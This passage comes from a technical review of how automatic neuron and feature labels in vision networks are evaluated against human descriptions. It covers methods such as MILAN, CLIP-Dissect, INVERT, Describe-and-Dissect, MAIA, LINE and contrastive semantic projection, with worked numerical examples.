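The gap between human and automatic descriptions is much wider here. When the network must put a retrieved picture in exactly the right cluster, automatic descriptions succeed 12.57% of the time, almost a third less often than human ones (18.35%). The gap narrows when the network is allowed five choices, with success rates of 30.21% for automatic descriptions and 34.30% for human ones. The full formula beats every simpler alternative, but some only slightly. On the tested clusters, its first-choice lead over searching with the most representative image is less than one picture in 700.

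The image-search test has weaknesses as a measure of description quality. A description scores well only if it makes a good search query, and the network has to sort web pictures that may look quite different from its training images. Both problems affect human and automatic descriptions, though perhaps not equally, since a search engine may work better with a short name than with a full sentence. Human descriptions tended to be shorter for purer clusters, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and purity.

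In a further experiment, Laina and colleagues showed people images from a cluster and its automatic caption, and asked them to rate how well the caption described the whole group, from 1 ("extremely bad") through 3 ("adequate") to 5 ("excellent"). People also said whether the caption suited at least one of the images, which can reveal a caption that fits only part of a mixed cluster.

Ratings rose with purity, much as the describability scores had. But some highly coherent clusters got low ratings because the captioner couldn't recognise fine-grained categories. The sorting test hardly penalises this failing because its wrong options are drawn at random.

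The participants rated only automatic captions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have preferred the human ones. A later study of neuron labels, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), used a design that would allow such a comparison. Crowd workers saw the ten images that activated a neuron most strongly, along with four competing labels. They rated each label from 1 to 5 and then picked the best. The researchers discarded a worker's answer if the worker had rated another label higher than the one they picked.

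### Whether captions could replace people

Laina and colleagues conclude that their system produces adequate descriptions, only slightly worse than the human ones. The experiment is weak evidence for the stronger claim that captioning software can replace human writers.

Nobody outside the project knows how good the human writers were, because the paper calls their texts "manual/expert" descriptions without saying who wrote them. If the researchers wrote them, they knew how the test worked and could write accordingly, whereas a hurried crowd worker might have done worse. Each cluster also had only one human description, so the scores can't measure how much writers differ.

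The choice of human writer can matter a great deal, judging by *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026). Murlidaran and Eckstein collected 20 crowd-written descriptions for each of 200 images, had 50 other people vote for the best, and used language-model embeddings to score how close other descriptions came in meaning to the winner. On everyday photographs, captioning systems from 2017 to 2022 did about as well as the four human descriptions with the fewest votes, so anyone who had collected only those four would have concluded that the software was as good as people.

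A more serious problem is that each wrong answer in the sorting test came from a random one of the 2,999 other clusters. Among the 2,800 pairs of images in the describability tests, only about one would be expected to compare a cluster with its nearest neighbour. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether human descriptions separate similar clusters better than automatic ones do. The image-search results show that a high score on an easy test can hide poor performance on a harder one. Automatic captions score 91.18% on the two-way choice but 7.88% when the network has to find the exact cluster.

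Automatic captions sometimes make fine distinctions. Laina and colleagues show captions that separate beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from full-length pictures of them. However, two examples can't show how often this happens.

A fairer test would use similar clusters as wrong answers, but only those that people can tell apart. Otherwise even a perfect description would fail, as example images often did with hard negatives. Suitable pairs exist. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) ran a set of image classifiers over ImageNet to list the objects, scenes, materials and textures in each picture. They trained a simple linear model to predict a picture's cluster from its ImageNet category, with and without these lists.

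With the extra information, the model could much more easily separate some pairs of clusters it had confused. For example, two clusters of French horns differed in whether a person was in the picture, and other clusters separated flying birds from perched ones. A short description could easily state either difference, and a test on such pairs would show whether human or automatic descriptions do so.

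The number of clusters also limits the conclusion. If all 16,800 answers were independent, the 1.1-point advantage for human descriptions would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.8 points, which excludes zero. But answers about the same cluster depend on the same description. A rough correction is to treat the 14 rows of the table as the observations and calculate the interval from how much the gap varies between them, which gives about −0.5 to 2.6 points. Ten clusters per range are therefore too few to show whether human or automatic descriptions are better, either within a range or overall, though the results suggest that the average difference is small when the only task is to tell a cluster from unrelated images.

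### Captioning since 2020

The captioner is now very dated, so the experiment may understate what software can do. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with a modern vision-language model. The 2022 follow-up replaced human judges with classifiers to cover more networks, and it didn't test descriptions. More recent studies with people are similar but test something different. Colin and colleagues never showed their participants a label, and Chiaburu and colleagues had 21 people name just two SAE latents and then predict where those latents would activate.

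Captioning software has improved greatly, at least for single images. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that multimodal language models from 2023 to 2025 came close to the human descriptions with the most votes. Progress was clearest on film stills of complicated social situations, where older systems had done worse than even the least popular human descriptions. Shown a boy grimacing as a nurse vaccinates him, a 2017 captioner produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 model described the injection and the boy's reaction. *CapArena* (2025), a large study of human preferences between detailed captions, also found that the best models, such as GPT-4o, match or surpass human writers.

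People may prefer a caption, or find it close to what a person would write, without being able to pick out the right image from it. *Cross Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* comes closer to the describability test. The researchers trained a captioner to write captions that distinguish an image from others, then tested whether people could identify the right image from them. On Conceptual Captions, the dataset Att2in had learned from, these captions helped people more than the dataset's own did. The dataset's captions are cleaned-up web text that wasn't written to help people identify images, so they are easier to improve on than captions people write for that purpose.

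Newer systems can describe a whole group of images rather than relying on a caption of one. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) asks a vision-language model a question about ten random images from a set and condenses the answers into a hypothesis, for example that the desert in the pictures is golden yellow. It also forms more general versions, such as "warm color", and uses a CLIP model to keep the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of the set. After many such rounds, a language model turns the statements it kept into a description. The 2020 system couldn't generalize across images in this way.

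Riccio and colleagues evaluated the result by comparing it with reference captions, using it in a task that involves comparing image sets, and asking 200 people about its readability and overall quality. On one of their two caption collections, a standard model that was given only one image from each set scored higher than their method on two of the seven measures. In that collection, all the images in a set share one caption, so a single image can be enough to guess it.

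The system checks only that each statement is true of most of the set. Unlike the 2020 formula, it doesn't compare the set with other sets while generating the description, so it can produce a long and accurate description that fits the neighbouring cluster just as well.

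## Human annotations as the reference standard for neuron labels

A sorting test needs new participants for every new set of descriptions. It takes less work to collect human labels for a set of features once, treat them as the right answers, and score every automatic label by how closely it matches the human ones. Hernandez and colleagues released such a collection, MILANNOTATIONS, with their labelling system MILAN.

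Three conditions must hold for a close match to a human label to show that an automatic label is accurate. The human label must be accurate, it must cover everything the feature responds to, and the wording of the two labels must be comparable enough that similar text means similar content. Each condition often fails.

### How crowd workers labelled 20,000 units

MILANNOTATIONS covers 20,272 units from seven networks. Six are versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The seventh is DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer. The MILAN project page gives the total as 17,000 units.

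Three Mechanical Turk workers described each unit. They saw its 15 top images with the active regions highlighted and had to write one sentence summarising everything inside those regions, which might show one thing or several. Workers had up to an hour but needed only about 30 seconds in early trials, and they earned eight cents per sentence.

To qualify, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and a 95% acceptance rate. They also had to choose the best description for each of two hand-picked units from another network. This test checks whether someone can recognise a good description, which is easier than writing one. Hernandez and colleagues do not report checking the finished descriptions against images that the workers hadn't seen.

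Sometimes the three sentences agree. For one ResNet unit, every worker described two similar things next to each other. The sentences differed for another unit, which the workers described as "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals".

### BERTScore as a measure of similar wording

Older measures of text similarity count shared words, so they miss paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), two common measures rate "people like foreign cars" as more similar to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

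BERTScore compares meanings word by word instead. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Each word in one sentence is then paired with the most similar word in the other. Suppose the human label has $m$ words and the automatic label has $n$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of human word $i$ and automatic word $j$. Then

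$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, $R$, measures how much of the human label has a counterpart in the automatic one. Precision, $P$, measures how much of the automatic label has a counterpart in the human one, and $F$ combines the two.

Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw scores, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. A score of 0 then means that two sentences are as similar as an average random pair, and 1 means that they are identical. The MILAN scores go down to 0.01, so they are evidently rescaled.

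Suppose a neuron fires on grass near animals, and a worker labels it "grass" while a program labels it "grass near animals". I use invented but plausible similarities of 0.98 between the two uses of "grass" and 0.86 between the worker's "grass" and each of "near" and "animals". Recall is then 0.98 and precision is 0.90, so $F$ is 0.94, or 0.69 after rescaling with $b = 0.8$. If the program had written the less accurate label "grass", it would have scored 1. The wrong label "grass near buildings" would also score 0.69 if "buildings" were as similar to "grass" as "animals" is.

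### MILAN and pointwise mutual information

MILAN is a captioning network that learned from these human sentences. For a unit with exemplar set $E$, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these image regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ for any unit. The difference shows how much more likely the label becomes once the images are known. A vague label such as "green areas" gains little because it suits many units and is fairly likely from the start, while "grass near animals" gains much more because it is very unlikely in general.

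In practice, subtracting the full $\log p(d)$ term produces ungrammatical labels, because it favours any phrase that people rarely write. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the term by 0.2. The table uses invented probabilities for the grass neuron.

| Candidate | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | Full formula | With weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green areas" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | 1.61 | −1.52 |
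| "grass" | 0.08 | 0.004 | −2.53 | 3.00 | −1.42 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.03 | 0.00002 | −3.51 | 7.31 | −1.34 |
| "grass animal sheep" | 0.0005 | 0.0000001 | −7.60 | 8.52 | −4.38 |

Without any correction, the chosen caption is "green areas". With the full correction, it is "grass animal sheep", which is barely grammatical. With the weighted correction, it is "grass near animals". As a further safeguard, MILAN considers only the candidates left at the end of a search for likely captions that keeps 50 candidates at a time.

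Both probabilities concern what people write, so MILAN predicts what a crowd worker would say, adjusted towards specific answers. The formula does not use the unit's responses to images outside the exemplar set.

### Agreement with people and between people

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on six of the networks and compared its labels for the seventh with the human ones. They did the same for Network Dissection, which gives each unit one concept from a fixed list, and for Compositional Explanations, which combines such concepts into logical formulas. The last column of the table shows how well the human sentences for the same unit agree with one another. All figures are BERTScores.

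| Network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN without correction | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN comes closest to the human labels on every network, and the correction for general probability always helps, though by only 0.01 on the last network. Agreement between people is low, ranging from 0.23 to 0.26 on the other three networks in the collection. On this scale, descriptions from two workers who saw the same highlighted regions were only about a quarter of the way from random sentences to identical ones.

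MILAN's descriptions also match human descriptions more closely than human descriptions match each other. On both ResNets, even Network Dissection's single-concept labels score higher than the agreement between people. These results probably reflect how agreement is measured more than how good the labels are.

One likely reason is how the scores combine the three human sentences, which the paper doesn't explain. When there are several references, Zhang and colleagues take the highest score. If the MILAN scores do the same, while the agreement between people is an average over pairs, the two columns aren't comparable. Suppose a label's scores against different references are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of three would then average about 0.13 higher than a single score. That is enough to raise 0.25 to 0.38, so a fourth worker scored this way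 might have done as well as MILAN.

Style may also matter. MILAN's labels average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words in total, while the human labels average 4.5 words and use about 4,600. A short, typical label can be more similar to each of three dissimilar sentences than those sentences are to one another.

MILAN's own scores are easier to compare, and they fall when it labels a network unlike those it was trained on. It averages about 0.43 on the two AlexNets when trained on 90% of a network's units and tested on the rest, but 0.35 on AlexNets when trained only on ResNets. The score for ResNets falls from about 0.32 to 0.28 when MILAN is trained only on AlexNets. The largest drop comes from a change of task. MILAN scores about 0.51 on BigGAN units when trained on other units from the same network, but 0.34 when trained only on classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues describe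 these tests as mainly a sanity check and don't offer them as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

### Concepts that people marked on images in advance

People can also annotate the images themselves, marking which concepts appear in each one with no particular feature in mind. A program then looks for the concept that best matches a feature's activations, so there is no need to compare two texts.

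Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, was the first to label neurons automatically in this way. Let $M_k(x)$ be the part of image $x$ where unit $k$ is active and $L_c(x)$ the part that people marked as concept $c$. The overlap score divides the area that the two share by the area that either one covers, with both areas added up over the whole dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

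A concept counts as a match if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but the active area is small by design, about 0.5% of the dataset. If grass covers 3% of the dataset and the grass neuron's active area lies entirely on grass, the score is 0.5/3, or 0.17. The neuron therefore qualifies for the label "grass", even though it is inactive on most grass. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the dataset can't reach 0.04 for such a neuron, even if it covers the neuron's entire active area.

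The linear model with which Laina, Asano and Vedaldi predicted a picture's cluster from its concepts, a method they call reverse probing, applies the same idea to a whole network. Its score is based on the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

$$I = H(\text{cluster}) - H(\text{cluster} \mid \text{concepts}).$$

With 1,000 equally large clusters, the first term is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If knowing the concepts leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely clusters, the second term is $\ln 7 \approx 1.9$, and the concepts account for the remaining 5.0.

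Predicting clusters from concepts, or reverse probing, can reveal structure that is missed by the more usual practice of predicting concepts from a network's representation. A network might keep red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in separate clusters without having any one direction that represents "red". A linear model trained to predict "red" would then fail, while reverse probing would show that each cluster corresponds to a combination of concepts. However, classifiers supplied many of the concepts, so the human annotation is partly indirect.

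Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, bring the approach to SAEs. They compared latents with 312 attributes that people had marked in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and with the 80 kinds of object marked in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A latent counts as on whenever its activation is above zero, and its match with an attribute is

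$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{images with the attribute where the latent is on}}{\text{images where the latent is on} + \text{images with the attribute}}.$$

One attribute may be spread over several latents. Suppose 100 images show a striped breast. One latent is on for 60 images, 50 of them striped, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.63. A second is on for 45 other images, 40 of them striped. Together they are on for 105 images, 90 of them striped, which raises the $F_1$ to 0.88. Klotz and colleagues therefore build small groups of latents. They pick the latent that best matches the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and pick the next latent for the images that remain. They stop after three latents or when adding another no longer raises the score.

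These groups matched attributes better than single latents did. To account for chance matches, the researchers subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights. On COCO, with up to ten latents per group, one type of SAE scored 0.34 above this baseline when it had 256 latents and 0.40 when it had 2,048. All the SAEs did much worse than a linear classifier that had learned the attributes directly.

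A latent can match a label well because it responds to things that often occur with the labelled feature. One latent matched "sports ball", but its top four images all had to do with tennis, and one of them showed no ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in a single attribute, such as a street with and without its umbrella. They used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes. If removing an object switches off the matching latents in 60% of pairs and never switches them on, the score is 0.6.

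Both the match with annotations and the response to edits clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Pach and colleagues' score, which measures how specialised a latent is, barely separated them. But the two new scores often gave conflicting results. For one SAE type on bird photographs, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the COCO SAEs that used CLIP, better-matching groups of latents responded no better to edits, and better-matching single latents responded worse. On birds, however, the two scores rose together.

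The edits are imperfect as well. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed, they rejected 10.7%. Latents matching attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Even so, the test gives better evidence of accuracy than any comparison with existing annotations, because it changes the image and records what the latent does.

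### Where human labels fail as the right answer

**The human label may be inaccurate.** MILANNOTATIONS workers were asked only about the highlighted regions, so a careful worker labeling the grass neuron should leave out the animals, even though the neuron doesn't fire without them.

More annotators wouldn't solve this problem, because they would all see the same 15 images and could all miss the same thing. MILAN also takes those images as input, and it was trained on descriptions from people who followed the same instructions, so it can make the same mistake and score higher for it.

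Annotations made in advance can be wrong. Klotz and colleagues looked at the top images for latents that matched "striped breast" and found a clearly striped bird that the annotators had marked as not striped. This error lowered the latents' score even though they had responded correctly to the bird.

The human label may be incomplete. For example, "Brown snakes" leaves out the chains and poles that another worker saw in the same exemplar set. A program that mentions snakes, chains and poles scores lower against that label because it includes the extra objects.

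A fixed list of concepts also has gaps. MILAN labelled one neuron "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in the concept lists of the two older methods. Klotz and colleagues found latents that seemed to respond to orange anywhere on a bird but were matched to the attribute "orange upperparts". Three of the top four images counted as errors because the orange was on the underside.

Reverse probing scores depend on which concepts have been annotated. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi scored an early version of MoCo at 47.7 out of 100 using ImageNet categories alone, and at 55.9 after adding objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other properties. The network was the same, so a low score can mean either that its clusters make no sense to people or that nobody annotated the right concept.

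**The wording may not be comparable.** Compositional Explanations scores between 0.01 and 0.03 against human sentences, far below Network Dissection. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to a smaller vocabulary and to complex formulas that lower precision. But a formula with "and", "or" and "not" could describe a unit's activations very well and still look nothing like a crowd worker's sentence. Descriptions can also be similar as text but contradict each other. For one unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines".

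BERTScore's record on image captions is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 12 captioning systems. Recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, but $F$ had a correlation of only 0.32. They still recommend $F$ for general use, mainly because of its results in machine translation, and the MILAN tests use $F$. Twelve systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives little reason to trust small differences in $F$ between labelling methods.

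The choice of measure matters even when the right answer is known. Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, so the class name is a natural reference. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues compared MILAN's labels for such units with those from their own newer method. The newer method scored 0.46 to MILAN's 0.28 on one measure of text similarity, but only 0.829 to 0.821 on BERTScore, which was apparently not rescaled.

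Bai and colleagues also tried giving every neuron in MILANNOTATIONS the same label, "depictions". It matched the human sentences better than the labels from any real method. They suspect that a generic word scores best because the annotations are very noisy and the workers often disagree, and they conclude that the dataset is an unreliable ground truth for comparing methods.

The experiment can't show whether the annotations are bad or the method of comparing them is. Two sentences could each describe a unit's images well and still share few words. Researchers could check whether the annotations are good by running the sorting test on the MILANNOTATIONS sentences themselves. In that test, "Depictions" would not help readers sort the images, because it fits every picture equally well.

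## How automatic labels are made and how they compare with people's

MILAN could label neurons only after people had described thousands of them. Most other methods need no human neuron labels and take their words from an existing dataset or a general-purpose model. They differ mainly in the evidence they use to choose a label, so they make different mistakes.

The spiderweb feature that Bouanani and colleagues describe shows these differences well. It is an SAE latent from a CLIP model. Nearly all its top images show a spider in a web, but the fifth-strongest shows a web with no spider. Pictures of spiders and insects without webs activate it only weakly, so "spider web" is a better label than "spider". Suppose the probing dataset has just five images, with these invented activations:

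| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Spider in its web | 9 |
| Empty web | 7 |
| Spider on a leaf | 2 |
| Butterfly | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 |

### Matching activations to a vocabulary

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) draws its neuron labels from the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each probing image. The method then compares each word's scores with the neuron's activations on the same images, and the best-matching word becomes the label.

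Plain cosine similarity between the columns worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got better results from a softened version of the pointwise mutual information that MILAN uses:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log \prod_{x} \bigl[1 + p(x \in B)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $B$ is the neuron's exemplar set, $p(x \in B)$ is the chance that image $x$ belongs to it, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$ for that image. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for words that are likely for any image. An image that is certainly outside $B$ contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. In practice, only the top 100 images affect the result.

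This makes it hard for another label to outscore "spider". Suppose $B$ has ten images, nine of a spider in a web and one of an empty web. For each of the nine, CLIP gives "spider" a probability of 0.6 and "web" 0.4. For the empty web, it gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The product is $0.6^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0010$ for "spider" and $0.4^9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0002$ for "web". If both words are equally common, "spider" scores almost five times as high. The image of a spider on a leaf would count against "spider", but it is not in $B$.

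CLIP-Dissect labels every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. When Oikarinen and Weng checked its labels for 500 random neurons, they considered 65.5% a good match. The quality of the labels depends heavily on the word list. For neurons in the last layer, where the class name is the correct label, the average text similarity between the method's label and the class name was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. With a list of single words, the method can't produce a label such as "grass near animals".

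*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which uses images whose contents people have already labelled, so it doesn't need a vision-language model. For each concept, INVERT calculates the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. A perfect match scores 1 and chance is 0.5. The calculation includes every image in the dataset.

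Bykov and colleagues mostly used ImageNet, where each photograph belongs to a single class, so the spider in its web would count as "spider" or "spider web", but not both. If it counts as "spider", that concept covers the images with activations 9 and 2. Their activations are higher than those of the other three images in five of six comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.83. "Spider web" covers only the empty web and scores 0.75, so INVERT would choose "spider". INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. "Spider OR spider web" covers 9, 7 and 2 and gets a perfect score, although the label is still too broad.

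Without a minimum coverage requirement, INVERT tends to produce narrow labels. For one neuron in ResNet-18, it returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 1%, they got a combination of public transport and motor vehicles that excluded cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

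A label like this says which images activate a neuron but not how strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict the strength with a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

The probabilities $P(c \mid x)$ that concept $c$ is present in image $x$ come from human image labels where they exist and from SigLIP otherwise. For the five images, 7 × web + 2 × spider predicts activations of 9, 7, 2, 0 and 0, and only the prediction for the butterfly is wrong. The weights also show that the web matters more than the spider.

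The method first finds the weights by fitting a regression that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds the explanation one concept at a time, trying the ten highest-weighted candidates at each step. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would add too little.

The regression uses the full range of activations because the top images account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 in turn and measured how the network's predictions changed. The top 15 images, the number MILAN uses, accounted for an average of only 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, though that is nearly nine times their share of the dataset. One neuron's explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, the same neuron responds to dog-like animals, which a method that uses only the top images would miss.

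### Captioning the top images and summarising

Describe-and-Dissect, the method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, generates its own labels. It adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset. BLIP, a captioning model, then describes each of the images and crops with the highest activations. Finally, the method prompts GPT-3.5 to condense the captions into five candidate labels, each using one to five words to cover most of what the captions have in common.

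GPT-3.5 works only from the captions, so "spider web" can become a candidate if BLIP writes "a spider on a web" for most of the images, but not if it writes only "a spider".

The method then tests each candidate label by making ten pictures of it with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It ranks all the pictures together by how strongly they activate the neuron, then averages the squares of each candidate's five best ranks. Suppose the only candidates are "spider web", with best ranks of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and "spider", with 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The averages are 19 and 58, so "spider web" comes first.

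The final score, however, multiplies the points for a candidate's placing by the CLIP similarity between its generated pictures and the original top images. With five candidates, first place is worth 4 points and second place 3, so the second-placed candidate wins if its pictures are more than a third more similar to the originals. This moves the label back towards whatever the top images show, including the spiders. In a test with 400 human ratings, the whole selection step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

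Summarising tends to produce short, general phrases, such as "patterned items" for one neuron with no clear theme. *LINE* attributes labels such as "various perched creatures" to the crops, because a crop can be hard to recognise and the captioner then describes it vaguely. Bai and colleagues found that removing the crops could also cause errors, because the captioner then described irrelevant parts of the picture.

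Newer multimodal models can caption and summarise in one step. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a single call that gives such a model up to five top samples and asks for one sentence. Adding heatmaps of where the studied model was attending improved early results. The labeller still gets only strongly activating examples, so it could make the same mistake with the spiderweb latent.

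### Running experiments on a feature

To find out whether a feature responds to the spider or the web, a researcher would test images of each without the other. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of work with MAIA, a GPT-4V agent that writes short programs to run experiments. MAIA can fetch the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit them and measure the neuron's activations. It can also have a separate instance of GPT-4V describe the results without being given the current hypothesis.

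MAIA often begins with the top images. For the spiderweb latent, it might list "spiders" and "spider webs" as hypotheses, then generate a spider on a leaf and an empty web. An activation of 2 for the spider and 7 for the web would favour "spider webs". The probing dataset doesn't need to contain either picture. MAIA is instructed to give a label that is specific and complete, and to join unrelated concepts with "OR". One example in the instructions is "grass surrounding animals".

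MAIA can still stop too early. In one case, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more than any of the top images had, and MAIA based an overly specific label on that one picture. The image tools also make mistakes, such as failing to remove an object when instructed to.

Running so many experiments is expensive. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for an SAE with thousands of features, but affordable once researchers have narrowed them to a handful. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compares labelling methods using crowd workers, reran MAIA with the newer and cheaper GPT-4o. On the first attempt, it failed to label about 10 neurons from one network and 20 from another.

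*LINE* replaces MAIA's free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label.

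For one neuron in ResNet-50, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, the language model supplied the highest-scoring label for a quarter of neurons. For the rest, that label was already in the starting list.

For the spiderweb latent, the starting list could contain the right label, since "spider web" is an ImageNet class. But LINE searches for the concept with the highest activation, which isn't always the best description. In the five-image example, "spider in its web" would score 9 and "empty web" 7, so LINE would favour a label that includes the spider, even though the feature also responds strongly without it. For a polysemantic neuron, the search may find one of its concepts and miss the others. LINE also can't find concepts that the generator is unable to draw.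 It failed on a feature for graduation attire, apparently because none of the starting labels were related to it.

### Comparing with similar images that don't activate the feature

Real photographs can also help show whether a feature responds to a spider or its web. For this reason, Bouanani and colleagues pair each top image with a similar one that activates the feature only weakly. A vision-language model wrote three labels for each of 200 SAE latents, producing 529 different labels from these pairs, compared with 390 from the top images alone.

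They also use the pairs to choose between candidate labels. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), extends the one in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which combines the CLIP vectors of the top images and looks for the label with the closest vector. CSP first removes from each top image what it shares with its paired image:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

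Here $\phi^+$ is the vector of the top image, $\phi^-$ is the vector of the paired image, and $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much to subtract. The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger activations.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for "web" and one for "spider". A picture of a spider in a web might be (0.6, 0.8), and its paired picture of a spider on a leaf (0, 1). Without subtraction, "spider" scores higher than "web", 0.8 to 0.6. The overlap between the two pictures is 0.8, so subtracting all of it leaves (0.6, 0), and "web" scores higher. Subtracting half of it leaves (0.6, 0.4), and "web" still scores higher.

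In the real experiment, older methods gave the latent labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web". But subtraction can remove too much. For a latent that responds to elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtraction removed the animal content, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 produced "African elephant".

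The right amount to subtract depends on how similar the pairs are. In a test on skin photographs, top and paired images had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction also removed much of the useful information. Even with well-chosen pairs, the label emphasises what separates the feature from its closest alternatives, which may be only part of what activates it. On ordinary photographs, images generated from CSP's labels activated the features more strongly than images generated from any competing method's labels, but Linear Explanations better predicted activations across all images.

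### Which automatic label people prefer

The crowd study of Describe-and-Dissect covered 800 neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best of four for 50.9% of the ResNet-50 neurons and 54.7% of the ResNet-18 neurons. CLIP-Dissect came second, at 23.1% and 19.4%. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's labels had an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection.

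All the competitors were automatic, so the study can't show how any of these labels compare with human ones. Workers also judged the labels against only the ten top images, so "spider" would look accurate for the spiderweb latent because nearly every one of those images contains a spider. Bai and colleagues selected the images by average activation over the picture, as their own method does, and acknowledge that selecting by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

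### Describe-and-Dissect and crowd-written labels

Bai and colleagues also compared their labels with MILANNOTATIONS, the collection of neuron descriptions written by people. To avoid the noisiest cases, they sampled 103 neurons from those in ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions had a CLIP text similarity to each other above 0.81. The table shows how closely each method's labels matched the human descriptions on average, using three measures of text similarity. The last column shows how closely the human descriptions matched each other.

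| Measure | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect | Always "depictions" | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet similarity | 0.197 | 0.139 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
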